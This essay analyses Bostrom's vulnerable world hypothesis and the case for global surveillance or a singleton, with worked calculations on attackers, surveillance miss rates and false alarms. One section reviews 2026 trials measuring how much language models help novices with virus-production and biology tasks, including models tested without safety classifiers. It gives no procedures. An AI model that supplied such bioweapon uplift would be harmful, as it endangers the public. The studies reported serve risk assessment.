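# The vulnerable world hypothesis, preventive global surveillance and the suppression of evolutionary competition

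## Two arguments for one central power

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world acquires much stronger means of policing individuals and coordinating states. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the claim its name in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He concluded that a general defence against inventions that make mass destruction easy would require real-time surveillance of the whole world's population. He had already made a different argument for centralizing power in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). That paper described how competition among future minds might eliminate everything that makes life worth having, and argued that if evolution leads there by default, only a single power at the top of the world order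 could prevent it.

Neither argument has a settled name. We can call the one that starts from the ease of destruction the "vulnerability argument" and the one that starts from competition the "selection argument". Both give a reason to concentrate power in one place, and both face the same objection, that a power strong enough to prevent destruction or suppress competition may be too strong for anyone to correct.

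### Two stories

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines instead that a bomb had required only an electric current sent through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

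Szilard cannot keep his discovery secret, because his colleagues will go on publishing unless he tells them why they should stop, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades Einstein and then President Roosevelt, and the United States bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the secret still gets out. Expelled students speculate about the reason for the ban, and some of them guess right. Employees let information slip, and scientists abroad make the discovery for themselves. The government could try to remove the materials instead, but metal is everywhere and broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time. After a few cities are destroyed, the authorities turn to paid informants, police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and on-the-spot execution for possession of forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In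 the pessimistic one, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from what remains.

The argument requires only a small fraction of people to be willing to carry out such an attack. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people, each able to destroy a city.

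In the other story, nobody intends any harm. It begins with "mind uploading", a hypothetical technique in which technicians scan a brain slice by slice, reconstruct its neurons and their connections in software, and run the result on a computer. The resulting mind, called an upload, could copy itself almost instantly. Bostrom imagines that some people upload and make many copies of themselves, and that a market then develops for individual mental skills. An upload that can rent an arithmetic module has little reason to keep its own arithmetic, and the same is true of language and eventually of decisions about its personal life. Some uploads prefer to stay whole, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them. The result might be a very wealthy and intelligent society in which nothing is conscious, so nobody benefits from it.

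Bostrom adds a milder variant in which the minds stay conscious but give up what they once enjoyed for its own sake (humour, love, games, art, friendship), because competitors who spend that time working pull ahead. Life becomes drab, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output. In both versions, the losers are the agents he calls "eudaemonic", who stay conscious and pursue activities that are worthwhile for their own sake.

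This story depends on the concept of "fitness", meaning how fast a type of agent or organization multiplies or gains resources compared with its rivals. Fitness in this sense is unrelated to merit. Bostrom remarks that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but its victory would not be a good thing.

### The dilemma

Punishment after the fact does not deter people who do not mind dying, so to stop the bomb-makers the state would need preventive policing, which means monitoring and interception reliable enough to stop a prohibited act before it happens. Preventive policing in one country would not be enough. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, a state that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom compares such a state, however well it governs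 in other respects, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists.

Dispersed power also fails in the upload scenario, but for a different reason. A country that taxed minds that outsource everything and subsidized those that don't would grow more slowly than a rival that did neither. In the long run, the rival would marginalize it or force it to drop the policy. Bostrom therefore holds that only a "singleton", one central power, could control evolution.

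In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency could block every threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The concept is much wider than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else, provided the code coordinated behaviour worldwide. However, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

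A central authority is any body with enough power to impose rules on everyone, whether or not it is a singleton. The vulnerability argument may require only a central authority. The global governance Bostrom describes in it must reliably settle disputes that could devastate civilization, but it could let states disagree about much else.

Concentrated power is dangerous because a singleton, which by definition can prevent any internal threat to its supremacy, can stop rebels and reformers as well as bomb-makers. Bostrom points out that in a world of many states, there are limits to how badly one of them can go wrong and for how long. Competitors overtake it or intervene, some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform. Under a singleton, he writes, "all the eggs are in one basket", because there are no other states to exert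 these pressures.

Both arguments therefore lead to the same dilemma. Nobody can stop the harm while power stays dispersed, but concentrating enough power to stop it would create an authority that nobody could restrain.

The dilemma is too simple as stated, and Bostrom would not accept it without amendment. On his account, a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals, and it could deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders as insurance against its own mistakes. A surveillance system might likewise need the consent of several independent parties before it could run. It is unclear whether such safeguards would hold against an authority that can, by definition, defeat every challenge from within. A world of dispersed power may also be less helpless than the stories suggest, for instance if defences can improve as fast as weapons.

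### Bangs and whimpers

Both the dangers and the proposed cure can count as existential risks. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. If such a threat comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. Extinction is the obvious case, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that people who study these risks want a broader notion because some outcomes would leave humanity alive and still be about as bad as its early extinction. One of her examples is an oppressive totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, so that most future people live in very poor conditions.

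Greaves notes that someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain that it would last. If the definition of existential catastrophe depends on how much value an event actually destroys, nobody at the time could be sure that one had occurred. She also examines definitions based on expected value, which count the losses an event makes likely and so can be applied sooner. Any proposal for a central authority faces the same uncertainty, since its founders could not know how it would turn out. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks already includes a misguided world government that permanently halts technological progress, and a repressive global regime that allows only a small part of what a good future could contain.

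In the same paper he sorted existential risks into four classes. A "bang" is the extinction of intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In a "whimper", a technologically advanced civilization arises but then evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree. In a "crunch", humanity never develops beyond a certain point, and in a "shriek" it does so only in a very narrow and disappointing way.

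The upload story is a whimper, and Bostrom names the erosion of human values by evolution as one of the two most probable whimpers. The bomb story fits its label less well, because hundreds of ruined cities are not extinction, and the pessimistic version, in which survivors who rebuild keep running into the same deadly knowledge, looks more like a crunch. In the 2019 paper Bostrom deliberately set a lower bar. He defined "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He wanted a threshold at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and he thought that harm well short of extinction would be enough. The vulnerability argument can therefore succeed with a smaller disaster than the one the selection argument concerns.

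The speed of the harm also matters for politics. Bostrom expects that governments could probably find the will for extreme measures after nuclear explosions in a few cities. A whimper, being gradual, might include no comparable event to create that will. It could still require early action because, as Bostrom observed in 2002, near-term choices may put civilization on a track that is later difficult or impossible to leave.

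*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the old scheme with four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The new names describe more exactly what humanity loses, but the old pair is still more convenient for distinguishing a sudden catastrophe from a slow one that every generation living through it could fail to notice.

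### Where the arguments came from, and what they leave open

Bostrom published the selection argument first. A draft of the evolution paper circulated in May 2001, three years before publication. He outlined it in eleven steps in an appendix to the 2002 paper, where he already used the word "singleton". In the 2006 singleton note, he wrote up informal remarks that he had published in 2002. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019.

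But the worry behind the 2019 paper goes back just as far. In 2002 Bostrom considered the possibility that a lone psychopath might one day destroy the biosphere by releasing self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. He argued that other countries could be justified in using force against a state that refused to regulate such machines. A few pages later he wrote that their spread and the prospect of "evolution into oblivion" might both require a coordinated global strategy. The singleton note also lists both dangerous arms races and undesirable evolutionary pathways among the problems that a singleton could solve. Bostrom pursued the two lines of thought separately in the 2004 and 2019 papers.

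Bostrom claims less for these arguments than summaries often suggest. He regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" says almost nothing about the drawbacks of mass surveillance and global governance because, he says, they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks the objections are weak. The hypothesis provides one additional reason in favour of such powers, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments.

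Bostrom is no less cautious in the evolution paper. He wrote it to cast doubt on the belief that evolution can be relied on to keep producing better things, and he says that nobody knows whether the bad outcome is the default. Even if it is, and even if only a singleton could prevent it, he treats what policies to adopt now as a separate question, partly because a singleton would increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. In the singleton note, he predicted that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but this does not imply that it will be a good one.

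Since Bostrom leaves the overall verdict open, much depends on how the two arguments relate. Intercepting a person with a weapon and adjusting the terms of competition among whole populations are different tasks, and an authority equipped for one might be useless for the other. Similarly, the critics' answers, such as a defensive technology that blunts an attack or a constitution that keeps power divided, may remove one danger but not the other. Two independent reasons for the same institution would ordinarily strengthen the case for it, but an institution that must perform both tasks may need wider powers, and need them for longer, than either argument would justify alone.

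## The vulnerable world hypothesis: when technology makes mass destruction easy

The easy bomb illustrates the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH), which Bostrom explains by picturing invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. The VWH is roughly that the urn contains at least one black ball.

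The exact version is conditional. If technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make it "extremely likely" that civilization is devastated, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world is in that condition when it has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something highly illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
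- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

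The present world has all three. Anarchy in this sense is a matter of degree and exists inside states as well as between them, since some murders happen even in a well-run state.

The threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Modern catastrophes have fallen far short of this. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population. Bostrom cites an estimate that global output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

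He also defines a stricter version, x-VWH, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. The destruction of several hundred cities could satisfy VWH but fall far short of x-VWH. Someone who accepts VWH but rejects x-VWH could therefore still have to decide whether to risk permanent tyranny to prevent a disaster from which humanity would recover.

A vulnerability begins with the dangerous discovery and lasts until protection becomes reasonably affordable or civilization loses the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

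### Four types of vulnerability

In a Type-1 vulnerability, which the "easy nukes" story illustrates, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the actions of people in the apocalyptic residual make devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it needs to be to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count as a civilizational vulnerability. If the same team could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

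Some arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion, so the number of successful attackers needed to reach the threshold falls quickly as the harm each can do rises:

| Deaths one attacker can cause | Attackers needed to kill 1.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

The 1,200 attackers in the top row would not have to cooperate or even know about each other. Bostrom thinks their existence almost follows from the law of large numbers, if any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause this kind of destruction, whether from ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. He finds many of the same motives among malicious hackers, some of whom have disabled city services for ransom. But hacking is far less destructive, and he accepts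 that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it, even if they are not fanatics. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During much of the Cold War, each superpower kept missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's arsenal in a surprise attack and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have survived relatively unscathed, and fear of being struck first could have pushed both towards war. He adds that a race to build superintelligent machines might have the same structure, if the leading developer had to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

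In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm can destroy civilization even though none of them could do so alone. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a hypothetical world where the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so ordinary driving and heating warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C.

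The last type, Type-0, covers accidental destruction. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. In 1942 Manhattan Project scientists had considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. If they had been wrong, everyone would have died. Bostrom's clearest example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden error.

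Type-0 fits the hypothesis less well than the other types. Bostrom stipulates that the key actors in a Type-0 case would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, because they have misjudged the risk. Better policing and stronger global institutions would not obviously correct a mistake in physics. A central authority might enforce more caution, but it might also make the same mistake with nobody outside it to object.

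### Why Bostrom rejects the milder remedies

Bostrom lists possible ways to protect a vulnerable world and argues that most of them fail as general solutions. This leaves him with surveillance and global governance.

Bostrom uses "technology" to include scientific ideas and institutional designs as well as machines, so giving it up altogether would come close to ending invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and if it succeeded, the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research is more sensible. He would discourage work on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, for example, because it could make bomb material easier to produce. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones also gives more time to prepare, but it does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence indefinitely.

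Secrecy fails, as in the Szilard story, because one person can break it. If 200 people know a secret and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for glass and batteries. Deterrence works on most people, but by definition not on the apocalyptic residual, who would attack even if they were certain to be caught. Caution by one laboratory or state does little when others press ahead, and a risk assessment improves safety only if it leads to some further measure.

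That leaves changing what people want. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, which at first looks far too low. He gives the reason without the calculation, but it is short. Let A be the number of people in the residual who could use a new weapon, and N the number who would have to use it to devastate civilization. Devastation follows if A is at least as large as N. Nobody knows N in advance, and Bostrom proposes to treat each power of ten as roughly equally likely over "several orders of magnitude". Halving A moves it down a logarithmic scale by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30 of one power of ten. If the plausible values of N cover k powers of ten, the probability of devastation falls by

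0.30 / k

which is 10 percentage points if k is 3, and 5 if k is 6. Bostrom does not say what k is, but values from three to six reproduce his figures.

Suppose the residual numbers 8,000 people (one in a million of the world's population) and N could be anything from one to a million. The probability of devastation, given that such a technology exists, is 3.9 / 6, or 65 per cent. With 4,000 people it is 60 per cent. Halving the 65 per cent would require shrinking the residual to about 90 people. If N never exceeds 1,200, as in the table above, going from 8,000 to 4,000 does not lower the probability, because both numbers exceed any possible N.

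The estimate depends on the assumption about N. If we had good reason to think the dangerous technologies would need several thousand attackers, halving the residual could be very effective. The estimate also leaves out indirect effects. Bostrom notes that a slightly more benevolent population might cooperate better, which would make other remedies easier to adopt.

Changing motives looks more promising for a safe first strike, where the actors are a handful of states. If the rival powers regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do, the ability to strike first would be much less alarming. The prospects are again discouraging in Type-2b cases. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half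 of humanity, given how little most people donate to global charity. If a dramatic rise in altruism doubled the gain needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent, it would prevent the disaster only if the private gain lay between those two figures. He concedes that charity may be a poor guide, because people might give up more to avoid causing harm than to do good.

The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Neither is sufficient alone. A state that can enforce any environmental law within its borders may still refuse to sign an environmental treaty, and perfect control over its citizens does not stop it from launching a first strike.

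This last step exposes a weakness in the argument. Bostrom rejects each milder remedy because it fails against some possible technology, but the two he keeps also fail individually, and he recommends them as a pair. A critic can reasonably ask why we should not combine the milder remedies too. His best answer is the worst Type-1 case, in which the knowledge is public, the ingredients are everywhere and the attackers do not mind dying. The milder remedies then fail even in combination, and only interception is left. Rejecting them therefore seems sound for the worst cases, but how much this should persuade us depends on how likely those cases are.

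### Is destruction getting easier?

If each generation of technology let individuals do more damage than the last, that trend would be one reason to expect such cases. The economist Robin Hanson discussed this in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, written before Bostrom's paper appeared in a journal. Many people in the technology world were then warning that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking were making small groups more dangerous. Hanson was sceptical, and had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms.

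He also cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the paper. Sandberg had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and the nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

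Both remarks are informal, one an unsupported assertion and the other a social media post, and neither settles the matter. Lethality per dollar includes the cost of building the weapon, which a thief does not pay. Still, Sandberg's point about support teams is a good one, because a weapon that takes hundreds of people to build and operate is largely out of reach of the apocalyptic residual, however many people it could kill.

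VWH does not require a trend. In the bomb story, destructive power is flat until one man's discovery makes it jump. The lack of a trend therefore cannot refute the hypothesis, but it removes what would have been the most direct evidence for it. The case then rests on our ignorance of what remains in the urn. Hanson worries about reasoning from very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes, since equally extreme scenarios may count against stronger governance.

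In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and proposes regulation only once a threat appears. He would rather map the space of possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" of a strategy game, and mark the dangerous branches. A good mechanic knows what each group of parts in a car does and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every part. Ćirković thinks technology can be mapped in a similar way, since even surprising inventions depend on neighbouring ones.

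This is a little unfair to Bostrom, who modifies the urn so that some balls are tied together and their texture gives clues to their colour. To show that mapping is feasible, Ćirković cites experts who wrongly called something impossible, such as Orville Wright on flights from New York to Paris. These examples weaken his case, because they are failures of technological forecasting and a map would consist of such forecasts. An accurate map would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look, which is a larger version of Szilard's problem of warning people without spreading the secret.

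Ćirković's other proposal concerns how people come to belong to the residual. Its membership can change, like that of the richest 1 per cent, and he argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of its members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites an alien invasion. Limiting totalitarian movements would therefore shrink the residual, and surveillance that became oppressive could enlarge it.

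The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how large the fraction is. Even if it were half, and policy prevented every such case, the risk would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent on Bostrom's logarithmic estimate. By the same estimate, an oppressive regime that doubled the residual would raise the risk by only about as much, which weakens Ćirković's warning. On this view, the size of the residual matters less than how many of its members can obtain the means of mass destruction.

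### AI and biology in 2026

This could change most in biology, because delivering a contagious pathogen does not require a large team. Biological attacks are nevertheless very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term survival, explains that most people do not want to commit terrorism and that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Bostrom's figure of one in a million therefore does not automatically apply to people who know how to make a weapon. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, worries that AI will weaken this protection by giving expertise to malicious but otherwise average people.

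Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this worry with a randomized trial. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

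That difference is not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With rates as low as those they observed, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of some benefit. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it has "some confidence there was not a large effect".

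If AI multiplied the number of capable attackers by 1.4, that number would rise by 0.15 of a power of ten on Bostrom's logarithmic scale. At the top of the range, 2.62, it would rise by 0.42. If the scale spans three to six powers of ten, that adds between 2 and 14 percentage points to the probability of devastation. This is a rough illustration, because someone who succeeds at one task is not necessarily a capable attacker. Small gains could compound over a long project. If each of five independent steps became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, overall success would become more than five times as likely. However, the trial left out some of the hardest parts. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

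The effect looks quite different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse. The study had only 57 participants, and it did not test whether they could carry out experiments.

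A natural explanation for the contrast is tacit knowledge, the manual and perceptual skill that people acquire by practice. Consistent with this, participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. It also reports that models from 2026 are more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, we can infer little from the 2025 result about what a novice could do with a newer model. Tacit knowledge would be a more durable barrier, because novices would still have to turn correct advice into a working experiment. An analysis of transcripts cannot show how often they would succeed.

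The developers' own findings are even harder to interpret. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for precaution, but it does not show that the models do help. The same article reports that in December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding covers only written instructions, and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale cautions that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook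 alone how to work out why an experiment has failed.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer of the AI model Beam ran before releasing it. Participants had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and novices using Beam produced lower-scoring plans than novices using a competing model, Kimi K3. The comparison helps assess whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models that people can already use, but it cannot show how dangerous those models are. No one tested the plans in a laboratory.

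According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Other AI tools may increase the harm that experts could do. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete viral genomes, 16 of which worked. Specialists made these viruses, which infect bacteria, not people. The work is still relevant to the other half of the Type-1 trade-off, because fewer attackers are needed when a weapon can kill more people. As long as only trained people in a few kinds of laboratory can do such work, Bostrom thinks that screening them more closely could substantially reduce the risk, though perhaps only for the first few years.

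## What preventive surveillance would have to do

Screening laboratory staff works only while the weapon requires a laboratory. Once an ordinary person can make it at home, nobody knows in advance whom to watch, so the state has to watch everyone. Bostrom sketches how it might do this in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could observe any inmate.

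### The High-tech Panopticon

Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" round the neck, a device with microphones and several cameras facing different directions. It would continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and software would classify what the wearer was doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. Usually nothing further would happen, but if the software detected something suspicious, it would relay the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a 24-hour office complex where a "freedom officer" would watch and listen.

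The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view. If that does not settle the matter, the officer can send an inspector, a drone or a rapid response unit. The police arrest only the few people who carry on after repeated warnings. Wearers may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most indoor spaces and vehicles.

The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can withhold faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see the full feed only if at least 10 of them voted to investigate. He deliberately chose Orwellian names to remind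 readers of the other ways such a system could be used.

Bostrom thinks that a state making full use of today's technology could already protect itself against a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. How much depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparation is, and whether it looks different from things people are allowed to do. The easy bomb would be hard to stop on all three counts, since putting glass, metal and a battery together might take a minute and look much like mending a torch. A pathogen might take weeks, which would give the state longer to notice, but growing viruses is also part of making some vaccines.

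Such close monitoring is mainly a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. It is less necessary in the "worse global warming" case, where emissions build up slowly, the state can punish polluters afterwards, and a few escaping punishment would do little harm. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance could easily make matters worse where the danger comes from states. It might help verify an arms treaty, but the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people.

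### Every state, and everyone in it

One state outside the system leaves all the others exposed. If one person in a million is an undeterrable destroyer, a country of 80 million would contain about 80 of them. If one success is enough for catastrophe, and nothing stops the people outside the system, keeping the chance of an unwatched destroyer to 1 per cent means leaving no more than about 10,000 people unwatched worldwide.

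That is the population of a small town. It is probably smaller than the number of officials, engineers and soldiers who would run the system, so the system would have to watch them as closely as everyone else. If a ruling group exempted itself and its guards, it could use up the whole allowance.

Bostrom calls a state that refuses to take part a "delinquent member of the international community". Such a state could in principle use another method if it prevented malicious use almost perfectly. Otherwise, an effective institution of global governance could compel the state to comply. Bostrom adds that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would also be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate.

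### How many attempts could get through

Suppose that the apocalyptic residual again numbers 8,000 people, that each of them makes one attempt and that the system misses each attempt independently with probability m. The chance that none succeeds is

(1 − m)^8,000

and the table gives its value for several miss rates.

| Attempts missed | Expected successes | Chance of no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
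| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 1 in 800,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

A system that stops 99.9 per cent of 8,000 attempts lets eight through. For a 99 per cent chance that none succeeds, it can miss only about one in 800,000. If 8,000 new attempts came every year, the remaining 1 per cent annual risk would add up to about 40 per cent over fifty years.

The requirement is much looser for weaker weapons. If each attack killed a million people, it would take 1,200 successful attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold of devastation. A system that stopped just over 85 per cent of the 8,000 attempts would keep the death toll below that threshold, though hundreds of cities would still be in ruins. The requirement is also looser if fewer people try. With 80 attempts instead of 8,000, a system that missed one attempt in 8,000 would have the same 99 per cent chance of stopping them all.

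The assumption that misses are independent is doubtful. Attackers who find a blind spot can tell each other about it, and a software fault or power cut can stop the system from monitoring many people at once. For the city bombs, these shared failures are the greater danger. If the system misses each attacker independently with a chance of one in 1,000, there is practically no chance that 1,200 attackers get through, but a single long outage could let them all through.

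It would also be hard to know whether a system was good enough. Testers could stage attempts and count how many the system missed. To be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate was below one in 800,000, they would need about 2.4 million staged attempts with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods they had thought of.

### False alarms

People plotting mass destruction are so rare that even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. If a test wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, screening the world's population once produces about 8 million false alarms. There are at most 8,000 real plotters, so a flagged person has at most about a 0.1 per cent chance of being one.

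Bostrom suggests that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that makes 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the test could wrongly flag at most one person in 10,000. The test that wrongly flags one person in 1,000 would be ten times too inaccurate even by that standard.

He suggests that states might try this policy if they had no universal monitoring. A false alarm in the Panopticon would usually do much less harm, since an officer would look at some video and perhaps ask a question. If the test ran once a day and each alarm took five minutes to review, eight million alarms a day would occupy about 83,000 people working eight-hour shifts, which is manageable for the whole world. The intrusion would be harder to accept, because if the errors were random, almost a third of humanity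 would set off at least one false alarm in a year.

Repeated screening catches more plotters if its errors are independent from one day to the next. A system with an even chance of detecting a plot on any given day would miss a twenty-day plot only about once in a million times. But a careful plotter who looks innocent one day will probably look innocent the next, so the extra days add little. False alarms can also repeat, and an innocent person with an odd hobby may set one off every day.

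Follow-up checks greatly reduce false alarms. If a second, independent check also wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, only 8,000 of the 8 million remain under suspicion, about as many as there are real plotters. But each added check is another chance to miss a plotter. If both checks must flag someone to confirm the suspicion, and each wrongly clears one plotter in 1,000, about 16 of the 8,000 plotters escape. For the two checks together to miss only one plotter in 800,000, each could miss only about one in 1.6 million.

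The citizen jury avoids part of this problem by requiring only ten of its hundred jurors to suspect a plot. Suppose each juror has a 30 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot and a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person. If the jurors err independently, the jury would miss a real plot about once in 2.6 million cases and wrongly suspect an innocent person in about 3 per cent of cases. But the jurors all see the same clip, so their errors would not be fully independent. If the clip doesn't show what matters, having more jurors won't help. The jury also sees only what the software has flagged.

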